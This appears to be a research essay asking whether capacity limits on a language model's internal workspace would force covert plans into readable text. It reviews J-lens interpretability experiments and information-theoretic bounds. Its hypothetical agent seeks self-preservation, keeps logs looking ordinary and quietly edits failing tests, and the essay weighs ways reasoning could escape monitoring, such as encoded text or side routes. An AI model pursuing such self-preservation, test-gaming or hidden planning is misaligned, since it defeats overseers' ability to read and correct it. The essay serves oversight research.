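# Capacity limits on internal workspaces and covert planning in language models

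## The argument from limited capacity and the background it needs

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are programs trained on very large amounts of human writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Most of the computation behind each piece does not appear in the text, and people who oversee a model can usually read only what it writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that much of a model's reasoning happens without being written out.

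A model might therefore settle on a strategy that its users would never approve, and pursue it without writing anything about it. The argument from limited capacity is that some strategies may be too large to hide in this way. A person can multiply 7 by 8 silently but uses paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, because the intermediate results do not all fit in the head. If a language model has a similar limit, a large enough strategy would not fit in the channel that carries its silent reasoning, and the model would have to write it down, where somebody could read it.

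The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has a related problem on its research agenda. Its *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls for proofs of what AI systems can and cannot hide, and proposes entropy and channel capacity among the tools. It lists problems about messages concealed in a model's output and about backdoors, which are behaviours that stay dormant until a particular input triggers them. The argument from limited capacity applies the same tools to the model's internal state.

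### Inside a language model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. For one Claude model, "crookedly" ends in the tokens "ook" and "edly". Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe compactly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, each of which reads this vector and adds something to it. The vector starts out recording little more than which token is at that position, and by the top of the stack it contains a prediction, which a fixed matrix converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The program then uses the scores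 to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Attention lets the computation at one position read internal results from any earlier position, provided that an earlier layer produced them. In practice, the program stores what attention will need in a key-value cache so that it does not recompute it for every new token. Information therefore moves up through the layers at each position and forward along the text, but never back down through the layers within a forward pass.

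A single forward pass can contain only a limited number of sequential steps because the number of layers is fixed. A model that needs a longer chain of reasoning can write its intermediate results as text and read them back as input. This reasoning, written before the answer, is called the chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues describe writing tokens as the model's only way to extend deliberation beyond the depth of the network. They add that this reduces bandwidth, because a token carries much less information than the vector it is produced from.

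### Bits, channels and what processing can do

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information by the uncertainty it removes. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits.

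Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because most of its tosses give little information.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. Learning that the number is even leaves three possibilities, or 1.58 bits, so it provides exactly 1 bit of information.

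A channel is anything that turns an input into an output, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Shannon proved that well-chosen codes can send information at rates as close to capacity as one likes with almost no errors, and that no code can reliably exceed capacity. For example, a wire that flips 11 per cent of the binary digits sent through it has a capacity of half a bit per digit, so a reliable message of 1,000 bits needs about 2,000 digits.

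The data processing inequality concerns what happens further along. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing cannot add information about the source. With two of these noisy wires in series, about 20 per cent of the digits arrive wrong, and the capacity falls from 0.5 to 0.29 bits per digit. A device between the wires might reduce the loss, but it cannot raise the total above the 0.5 bits that came through the first wire. The inequality holds only if the information has no other route. If a side wire runs from the source to the far end, the capacity of the main wire no longer limits what arrives there.

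### What counts as a covert plan

Researchers use "planning" broadly. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) use it to mean "organizing intermediate computations to support coherent long-range generation" in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. Anthropic found that Claude picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in it, which counts as planning under this definition. Claude doesn't state the plan, but the reader sees it carried out a few words later. Covert planning is narrower. It means choosing and pursuing a strategy without showing it in the output or in the written reasoning.

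Even in the narrow sense, "plan" covers three things of very different sizes. Suppose a model running as an agent on a company's servers has come to favour its own continued operation. Staying in operation is a standing goal. Training may have left it as a disposition in the network's weights (the fixed numbers that determine what each layer does), so the model need not consider it afresh each time. Deciding to make itself hard to replace, rather than copy itself elsewhere or lobby the staff, is a choice of strategy. A choice among eight equally likely strategies would amount to three bits.

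A detailed sequence of steps is larger still. It specifies which systems to touch and in what order, how to keep the logs looking ordinary, and what to do if an administrator asks questions. Specifying ten steps, each with eight equally likely options, takes thirty bits, and every contingency adds a branch with its own steps.

Whether models form plans of this last kind is an open research question, even for harmless tasks. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a model's internal states encode a global plan for a piece of reasoning, as opposed to supporting one local step after another. A model that works step by step could still reach an outcome its users did not want, but it would never hold a complete plan for getting there.

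### Where the idea of a workspace comes from

The idea of a small channel for deliberate thought comes from the psychology of consciousness. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that run in parallel and largely independently, such as those that recognise faces, parse sentences or keep the body upright. As Dehaene (2026) summarised in a lecture at the Collège de France, Baars added that at any moment a single coalition of processors sends its output to a "capacity-limited system that broadcasts information to all other processors". This system, called the global workspace, makes its content available to speech, memory and the control of action all at once, and in Baars's theory this availability makes the content conscious.

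Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, put the content of a conscious moment at one to four unrelated items and suggest that this limit may be a biological trade-off for global access. Signals broadcast everywhere interfere with one another, so only one broadcast can occur in any period of 100 to 200 milliseconds. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access*, reach a similar limit from a model of simulated neurons with long-range connections. When one representation wins the competition for the workspace, the neurons that encode it stay active and suppress the others. That representation occupies the whole workspace, including the silenced neurons, so a second one cannot enter at the same time.

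The link between the workspace and planning is also older than language models. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, base it partly on an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz. Volunteers had to classify a string of characters as red or green, and just before each string the word RED or GREEN appeared. People normally respond faster when word and colour agree. The experimenters made the two disagree on 75 per cent of trials, so the word became a useful clue to the opposite colour. The volunteers learned to use this clue and became faster when word and colour disagreed, but only if they could consciously see the word. When the experimenters masked it, the word still had its usual automatic effect, and the volunteers responded faster when word and colour agreed.

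Dehaene and Naccache tentatively generalise from such results that nobody can unconsciously plan a novel strategy, evaluate it, control its execution or correct its errors. They call this part of their article more speculative than the rest. They also qualify the claim by noting that practice can make a demanding task such as driving automatic, so that it no longer needs conscious control. Whether a task needs conscious control also doesn't depend on how much computation it takes. Recognising a face takes a great deal of computation but happens without effort, while subtracting 8 from 21 takes very little but requires attention.

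In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that Claude models contain a small set of internal representations, the J-space, which the models use for verbal report and flexible reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time". This gave the workspace idea a candidate counterpart in language models, which researchers can inspect and measure. In an invited response, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) count limited capacity among the parallels with the brain. They also list differences, including that the brain sustains the content of its workspace through recurrent loops, which a forward pass lacks.

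### The four premises

With a workspace of limited size in the picture, the argument from limited capacity runs as follows.

1. ROUTE: deliberate planning passes through the workspace.
2. SIZE: the workspace holds at most C bits at a time.
3. NO OTHER STORE: the model cannot keep a plan anywhere else between uses.
4. NEED: a dangerous strategy requires more than C bits at once.

Therefore the model must write such a strategy out or abandon it.

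Suppose, for illustration, that C is 200 bits and the strategy requires 1,000. The model has to work on the strategy in the workspace (ROUTE), where only 200 bits of it fit (SIZE). It cannot hold the remaining 800 elsewhere in the network for later use (NO OTHER STORE), and it cannot do without them (NEED). The model therefore has to write them on the page, or it has no strategy to pursue. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the four premises.

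ROUTE is a claim about deliberate planning, in which a model works out something new. Like the theory of human consciousness it descends from, it allows well-practised behaviour to run without the workspace. It is a stronger claim than the one made by Gurnee and colleagues, who found the J-space but decline to claim that every sophisticated plan a model might execute must be represented there.

SIZE requires a figure in bits, which a count of concepts alone does not provide, because the number of bits a concept carries depends on how many alternatives it excludes and how finely its strength can vary. "At a time" means at one token position, since a transformer has a separate residual stream, and so a separate workspace, at each position. One general reason to expect a small C would be the information-bottleneck theory, which holds that deep networks learn compressed representations that keep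 what predicts a target and discard the rest.

With NO OTHER STORE, the argument meets the condition of the data processing inequality. A limit on the workspace limits the plan only if no side route exists. In a transformer, the possible side routes are the key-value cache, the weights, and the part of the residual stream outside the workspace. If one of them could store a plan and return parts of it on demand, the plan could exceed 200 bits even though the workspace never held more than 200 at once.

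Whether NEED is true depends on the kind of plan involved (a goal, a choice of strategy, or a full sequence with contingencies) and on the words "at once". An agent that decides each step as it comes may use thousands of bits over a week but only a handful at any moment.

The conclusion also leaves the model two ways to plan covertly. First, it might write its strategy down in a code that an overseer can't understand. UK AISI treats the limits of such encoding as an unsolved problem. It notes that cryptographically strong methods of hiding messages usually require much deeper circuits than a language model has available for its internal computation, so it is unclear whether a network could learn them. Second, a model that abandons one strategy may still pursue a simpler one that fits into C bits.

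## The workspace: evidence that silent reasoning uses a shared channel

ROUTE, the first premise of the argument, is that deliberate planning passes through the workspace. If so, changing the contents of the workspace should change a model's plans, and emptying it should leave the model unable to plan. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments of both kinds, most on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some also on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The researchers first needed a method for finding the workspace.

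### How the Jacobian lens works

Psychologists usually treat being able to report something as a sign of being conscious of it. Gurnee and colleagues borrowed this criterion and looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later in the text.

The method starts with a small change to one number in h_ℓ,t, the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes up through the remaining layers and, through attention, to later positions, shifting the vector at the top of the network at every position t′ from t onwards. For small changes this relation is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it completely. If each vector has 5,000 numbers, the Jacobian is 5,000 by 5,000. Each entry gives the change in one number at the top per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ.

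A Jacobian computed on a single text mixes two things: the model's general tendency to produce a word when some direction is active, and whatever the model happens to be doing with that direction in this text. In "The opposite of hot is", for instance, strengthening the representation of "hot" makes "cold" more likely. In most other texts it does nothing of the kind. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

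J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Here E stands for the average. Averaging mostly cancels out one-off uses such as the antonym, which leaves a direction's general effect across contexts.

The last step uses the unembedding matrix W_U, the fixed matrix with which the model converts its top vector into a score for each token. Applied to an activation, the J-lens gives

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

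where norm is a rescaling step that the model itself uses, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation disposes the model to produce. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token, so there is a direction for "spider", another for "orange", and so on through the vocabulary.

Two older tools also turn activations into words. The logit lens applies W_U directly to the middle layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates, and in early layers it mostly returns fragments. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by training on the model's final predictions, and it tends to skip to the answer. On a prompt that leads to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 100 at the top), while the J-lens gave "color",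 then "Mars", then "red". This difference is important for a test of ROUTE because the test is about the intermediate steps.

A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can jointly produce any activation. If the workspace included everything they can produce, it would exclude nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that only a few J-lens vectors can produce, usually no more than 25, added together in any strength but never subtracted. Any activation then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance, or how much activations differ from case to case.

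In one demonstration, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" from earlier to later layers. It switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the last few layers. Readable content like this appears between about layers 38 and 92.

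### Swapping one concept for another

A readout cannot establish ROUTE, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues therefore altered the J-space to test whether a model uses it. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to work out "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions at every token position and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation that measured 3.0 along "spider" and 0.2 along "ant" would measure 0.2 and 3.0 after the swap. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

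In symbols, the two J-lens vectors form the columns of a matrix V, and the strengths are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. If σ exchanges the two entries of c, the new activation is

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 such two-hop prompts, in which a model must infer an unstated link and then retrieve a fact about it. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

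Swaps of the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer ("8" for "6"). If the "spider" vector contained a trace of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should have started to work at the same depth.

So the contents of the J-space can redirect an answer. ROUTE is the stronger claim that the reasoning has no other path. The researchers tested this in a further experiment on 90 two-hop prompts. For each unstated concept, such as China, they averaged the activations from many prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. This gave them a representation of "China" made without the J-lens. They then split it into the part inside the J-space, which carried 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the part outside.

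Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of trials, about as often as swapping the plain J-lens vectors (60 per cent). Swapping the part outside did so in 28 per cent. Later layers might have rebuilt the concept within the J-space from the outside part, so the researchers repeated the outside swap while clamping the relevant J-space strengths to their original values, and the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

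This is the study's most direct support for ROUTE. Most of the representation lay outside the J-space, but that part hardly affected the answer once the path through the J-space was blocked. But swaps along the J-space part failed in nearly 40 per cent of trials. The J-lens vectors may be poor approximations in those cases, or the model may have reached its answer by another path.

These figures all concern fact retrieval. The evidence on planning is thinner and consists mainly of examples. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which indicates that the model was choosing its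 words to fit the planned ending.

Another example is closer to a choice of strategy. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and included whether the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to answer with a single letter, either repeating its last choice or switching. The readouts contained words like "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Exchanging them reversed the answer in both directions. This is a strategy in the sense that matters for covert planning, but it contains at most one bit of information.

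The workspace is also supposed to be shared, so that many processes can use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same swap, for example France for China, in prompts that asked for the capital, the language or the continent. Across four categories of concept and sixteen kinds of question, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps of number words worked in none of 48. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small integers outside the workspace, or may represent them inside it in a form that the J-lens vectors for number words do not match. Only the first explanation would count against ROUTE, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

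### Emptying the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues used ablation, which means removing part of a network's activity. At each token position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the activation's component along each of them to zero. They excluded the vectors for the tokens that the model was most likely to write next, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning but not the output itself. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

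The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to almost zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed far less. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something the model had inferred about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The text stayed fluent but became generic.

Sonnet 4.5 was also tested on fourteen tasks. Under heavy ablation, it did about as well as before on five of them: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on seven others: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering open trivia questions, two-hop reasoning, translating, and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks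 used the same mathematics problems, but only one let the model write out its steps. Ablation reduced performance much less on that task, as expected if silent reasoning relies on a channel with limited capacity.

The pattern fits ROUTE, although the tasks differ in more than their need for deliberation. Nearly all the tasks on which performance held up require a choice or a judgement about material in the prompt, while most of those on which it fell require the model to generate something. Performance also fell on open trivia questions, which need little deliberation by human standards. None of the fourteen tasks measures planning towards a goal, unless choosing rhymes for a sonnet counts.

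One smaller experiment is relevant to concealment. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did not describe. After they removed the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector from the late part made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. On these 63 items, the model needed the concept in the early part of the workspace to withhold a word and in the late part to say it. Withholding one word on request is much simpler than hiding a strategy, but the result suggests that deliberate suppression uses the workspace.

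Dehaene and Naccache suggested another test, based on the finding that people need conscious access to link two events across a delay. In the language model version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. They report preliminary results from Anthropic in which emptying the J-space impaired the model's completions when other words separated the two, but not when the two were adjacent.

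### What runs without the workspace

A model can still do some tasks normally when its J-space contains the wrong information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The same pattern held across eight passages in different languages.

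The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, including those the swap did not affect. A concept can therefore be in the J-space without the model using it for the current task.

To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track the number of characters on the current line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the J-lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, number words appeared at twenty positions, and it answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. The pattern was the same in eleven passages. The model tracked the count throughout, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or do something unusual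 with it.

Line wrapping is an awkward case for ROUTE because it bypasses the workspace, even though it involves tracking a quantity over many tokens and acting when a threshold approaches, as a covert plan might. Training texts contain an enormous number of line breaks, which probably allowed a circuit to develop that goes straight from the count to the break. Misbehaviour could come to bypass the workspace in the same way. If training has rewarded an agent thousands of times for quietly editing a test that it could not pass, the agent may learn a direct link from the failing test to the edit, with no need to reason about what to do.

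When Gurnee and colleagues audited Claude models, they found words such as "manipulation" in the J-space while the text showed no such intent. But they also raise the possibility of a direct link that bypasses the J-space, which is one reason they don't rely on the J-space to reveal every plan.

ROUTE covers only deliberate planning, so applying it requires a way to tell which plans are deliberate. Gurnee and colleagues remark that one could define a process as automatic if it does not depend on the J-space. That definition makes ROUTE true but useless, because we would have to find out whether a dangerous plan used the J-space before we could tell whether it was deliberate. They also propose a more informative criterion, which is that a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever process the context calls for, but not when the connection is fixed in advance.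 By this criterion, a strategy that a model invents on the spot would need the J-space. However, Gurnee and colleagues concede that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use it.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it has none for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to cover such concepts. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, then averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. When they swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of Swan Lake's composer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not change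 the answer this way.

This limitation makes ROUTE easier to defend, because a plan missing from the J-space may still pass through the part of the workspace that the J-lens cannot reach. But every concept added to the workspace to defend ROUTE also raises C, the number of bits the workspace can hold, and so allows larger plans to fit inside it.

A more serious problem is that the J-lens returns a list of separate concepts without showing how they fit together. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that plans to deceive its user and a user who plans to deceive the model. The two situations involve the same concepts and differ only in who does what to whom, which researchers call binding.

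Dawlah and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, on sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activations which role a person had. The classifiers were right 98 to 99 per cent of the time using the full residual stream at the end of the sentence, 95 to 98 per cent with the J-space part removed, and 57 to 59 per cent using the J-space part alone, where guessing gives 50. Classifiers using a random set of directions of the same size did slightly better than those using the J-space.

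If this holds for plans, it weakens ROUTE considerably. A plan consists largely of bindings, which specify who acts, on what, and in which order. The concepts would pass through the workspace, but the bindings that make them a plan would bypass it, so no limit on the workspace would constrain those bindings.

There are reasons not to go that far yet. The high scores hold only within a pair of words. Classifiers trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students did worse than chance on drivers and passengers, so they had not found a general code for roles at that position. The sentences also state explicitly who did what, so a model only has to parse them, and Gurnee and colleagues place parsing outside the workspace. Dawlah and colleagues did not test roles that a model assigns in its own plan.

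Dawlah and colleagues' ablations gave mixed results. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active J-space directions at the word for the person reduced accuracy on questions about who did what from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on a comparable memory question stayed at 92 per cent. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the model evidently uses the J-space for binding in some way. In the other two models, they found no damage specific to binding.

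Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the bindings by pushing activations along a direction for "agent" or "patient", but this had no more effect than pushing along unrelated directions. The result is weak evidence because a basic check on the method failed. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" using the method of Gurnee and colleagues should have shifted the relevant probability by at least five percentage points, but it shifted it by less than half a point in all three models. Dawlah and colleagues made their swaps at a single layer, whereas the original experiments covered a band of layers, so their intervention may have been too weak.

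J-lens readouts in the lowest third of the network are mostly noise, either because these layers contain nothing that belongs in a workspace or because the averaged Jacobian works poorly so far from the top. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. They fed the model blends of two country names and measured, without the J-lens, whether the activations resembled one country or the other. In the early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38, where the J-lens readouts also become legible, they settled on one of the two countries.

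A modified tool, the R-lens, is meant to give better readings in early layers. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), it changes only the rules for tracing influence backwards from the output, not the model's own computation. Until such tools show whether deliberate planning takes place in the first third of the layers, a defender of ROUTE has to assume that it doesn't.

### Replication on an open model

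Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic gave an advance draft to Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. They built their J-lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000, which should reduce accuracy only slightly, judging by the original study.

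Several results carried over. Swaps changed what the model reported, though only weakly, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect on the readouts. Experiments on prompts in other languages and on misspelled words also worked. The network was divided into bands of layers, though less cleanly than in Claude.

The two-hop recall results in Qwen were ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. A model might represent "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a direction that means "capital of". Replacing "France" would then alter "Paris" without any second step of reasoning. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained many such pairs. Through much of Claude's workspace, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, which counts against this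 explanation in Claude's case.

The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda considers experimental error or the weaker model a plausible cause. The poetry failure matters for ROUTE because the planned rhyme is the clearest case of planning in the original study. Until someone reproduces that result in other models, the evidence that planning in particular uses a workspace comes only from Claude models.

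Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean". The team also found that these tokens appeared in the J-space when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line of verse that at first looked like prose. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," Qwen normally explained the joke. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Chinese phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. If this preliminary finding holds up, the J-space can contain something like an instruction about what to work out next, which would be closer to planning than a retrieved fact is.

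### Why a shared channel is plausible, and whether it is one channel

Before seeing any of these results, Nanda expected models to have some kind of working memory. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass, a model must first get 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Some layer has to produce the 7 and a later layer has to use it. The residual stream is the only connection between them, so the 7 must be somewhere in it.

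Factual recall is another reason a common format is useful. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before the text has shown whether his sport will be relevant. Many other names also lead to that concept, and many processes may need it later. It is therefore efficient for the model to represent "basketball" in one consistent way that all of them can use, much as programmers agree on a standard interface between parts of a program.

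The first half of this reasoning applies to every intermediate result, but it implies only that the results use the residual stream, which is far larger than the J-space. The second half implies a shared format, but only for content that many processes use. Nanda points out that if just one circuit produces a concept and one other circuit reads it, they don't need the common format. A well-rehearsed plan could rely entirely on such dedicated connections, but this would be hard for a plan that has to draw on whatever the model knows about servers, people and passwords.

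The J-space may not be a single channel. In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that certain representations in these models are available for both report and reasoning. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the representations form a single stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. Without such mechanisms, the representations used for arithmetic and those used for creative writing might be largely separate. SIZE would then need a limit for each channel, and a model could spread a plan across several channels.

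The best evidence for a single stream comes from attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of heads that copy J-space content unusually strongly and accurately. They inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. Switching off those heads cut the rate to 9 per cent, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the scores used to identify the heads are averages, and each head may relay only fragments of the J-space.

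## Capacity: dimensions, bits and usable information

SIZE needs a limit in bits, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-space by the number of active J-lens directions and by shares of variance.

The word "capacity" adds to the confusion. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish seven quantities that researchers discuss under that name. For hidden plans, five meanings matter:

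- Dimensions: how many numbers it takes to specify the state of the channel.
- Share of variance: how much of the variation in the model's activations lies in the channel.
- Active concepts: how many recognisable concepts the channel contains at one time.
- Bits: channel capacity in Shannon's sense.
- Usable information: how much of this a reader with limited computing power can extract.

A channel's capacity can be small by one measure and large by another. The J-space, for instance, holds few active concepts but may span as many dimensions as the whole residual stream. The number of bits depends on how many concepts there are to choose from and how finely their strengths vary. Choosing three active concepts from a list of 8 allows 56 combinations, which is less than 6 bits. Choosing three from a list of a million gives about 57 bits, or about 69 if each concept can also have any of 16 strengths.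 How much of the information is usable depends on the reader. The owner of an encrypted disk may be able to use trillions of bits stored on it, while a thief without the key can use none of them.

### Why few dimensions do not mean few bits

A single number can encode a whole novel. We can give each letter a two-digit code, from 01 for A to 26 for Z, and write the codes in order after a decimal point. CAT becomes 0.030120, and a novel becomes a number with about a million decimal places. If a model could store and read this number exactly, it would need only one dimension to hold the novel.

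Noise or finite precision therefore limits how much information a channel can carry. Suppose a channel consists of d numbers, each between −R and R, and a reader cannot distinguish values closer than δ. Shi and colleagues show that the channel then carries at most d log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, each number has 201 distinguishable values and carries 7.7 bits. Making the reader ten times as precise adds only 3.3 bits per number.

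Random noise has a similar effect. If each dimension receives independent noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a standard result of information theory gives

capacity = (d/2) log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

where the ratio is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, in each dimension. One dimension at a ratio of a million carries about 10 bits. The signal then varies over a range about 1,000 times as wide as the noise, which leaves room for roughly 1,000 distinguishable levels, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At a ratio of one, the noise is as strong as the signal and a dimension carries only half a bit, but 8,192 such dimensions carry 4,096 bits.

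Capacity in bits grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but only with the logarithm of signal strength. Spreading the power of the one strong dimension evenly over 8,192 dimensions, with the same noise in each, would raise the capacity from 10 bits to about 28,400.

This is also why a small share of the variance can carry many bits. For example, a vector might contain one number whose signal has a variance of a million and a thousand numbers whose signals have a variance of 1 each, with noise of variance 1 in every number. The thousand small numbers account for 0.1 per cent of the signal's variance but carry 500 bits, while the large one accounts for the rest and carries 10. So the finding that the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance does not limit how many bits it can carry.

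### Precision in a real network

A transformer adds no random noise to its residual stream, so the same input gives the same activations. With exact real numbers, the mutual information between the input and the activations could be infinite. But computers store numbers with finite precision, so a residual stream of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most 131,072 bits.

Models do not seem to need all of this precision. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) reports that keeping a language model's residual stream at 8 bits per number raises the loss (the average surprise at the next token) by at most 0.046 nats, or 0.07 bits, if each token position has its own scale. If all positions share one scale, the loss rises by 5.79 to 9.03 nats, which ruins the model. A shared scale has to cover the most extreme values, so ordinary ones round to nearly zero. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free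 Transformers* (2026) finds that standard transformers accumulate such extreme values from layer to layer. Both scaling methods use 8 bits per number, but the shared scale produces a larger rounding error relative to the signal. The Gaussian formula depends on the same ratio.

A model that really runs at 8 bits can hold at most about 65,536 bits per position at this width, about 4,000 times what a token can carry. *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that picking one token discards the alternatives and their relative probabilities.

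The true figure may be far lower, because many of the numbers may vary together. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) counts only "effective" dimensions and multiplies that count by the logarithm of the number of distinguishable values per dimension. If 1,000 of a vector's numbers varied independently and each had 16 distinguishable values, the ceiling would be 4,000 bits.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the entropy of hidden states directly in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They trained a small network to translate each state into a string of zeros and ones and back, with a penalty for using more entropy than necessary. On artificial data with a known number of random bits, the method recovered that number. They also applied it to the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model, as it read 262,144 texts. At each layer,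 the entropy rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, which they interpret as a fixed bandwidth per layer.

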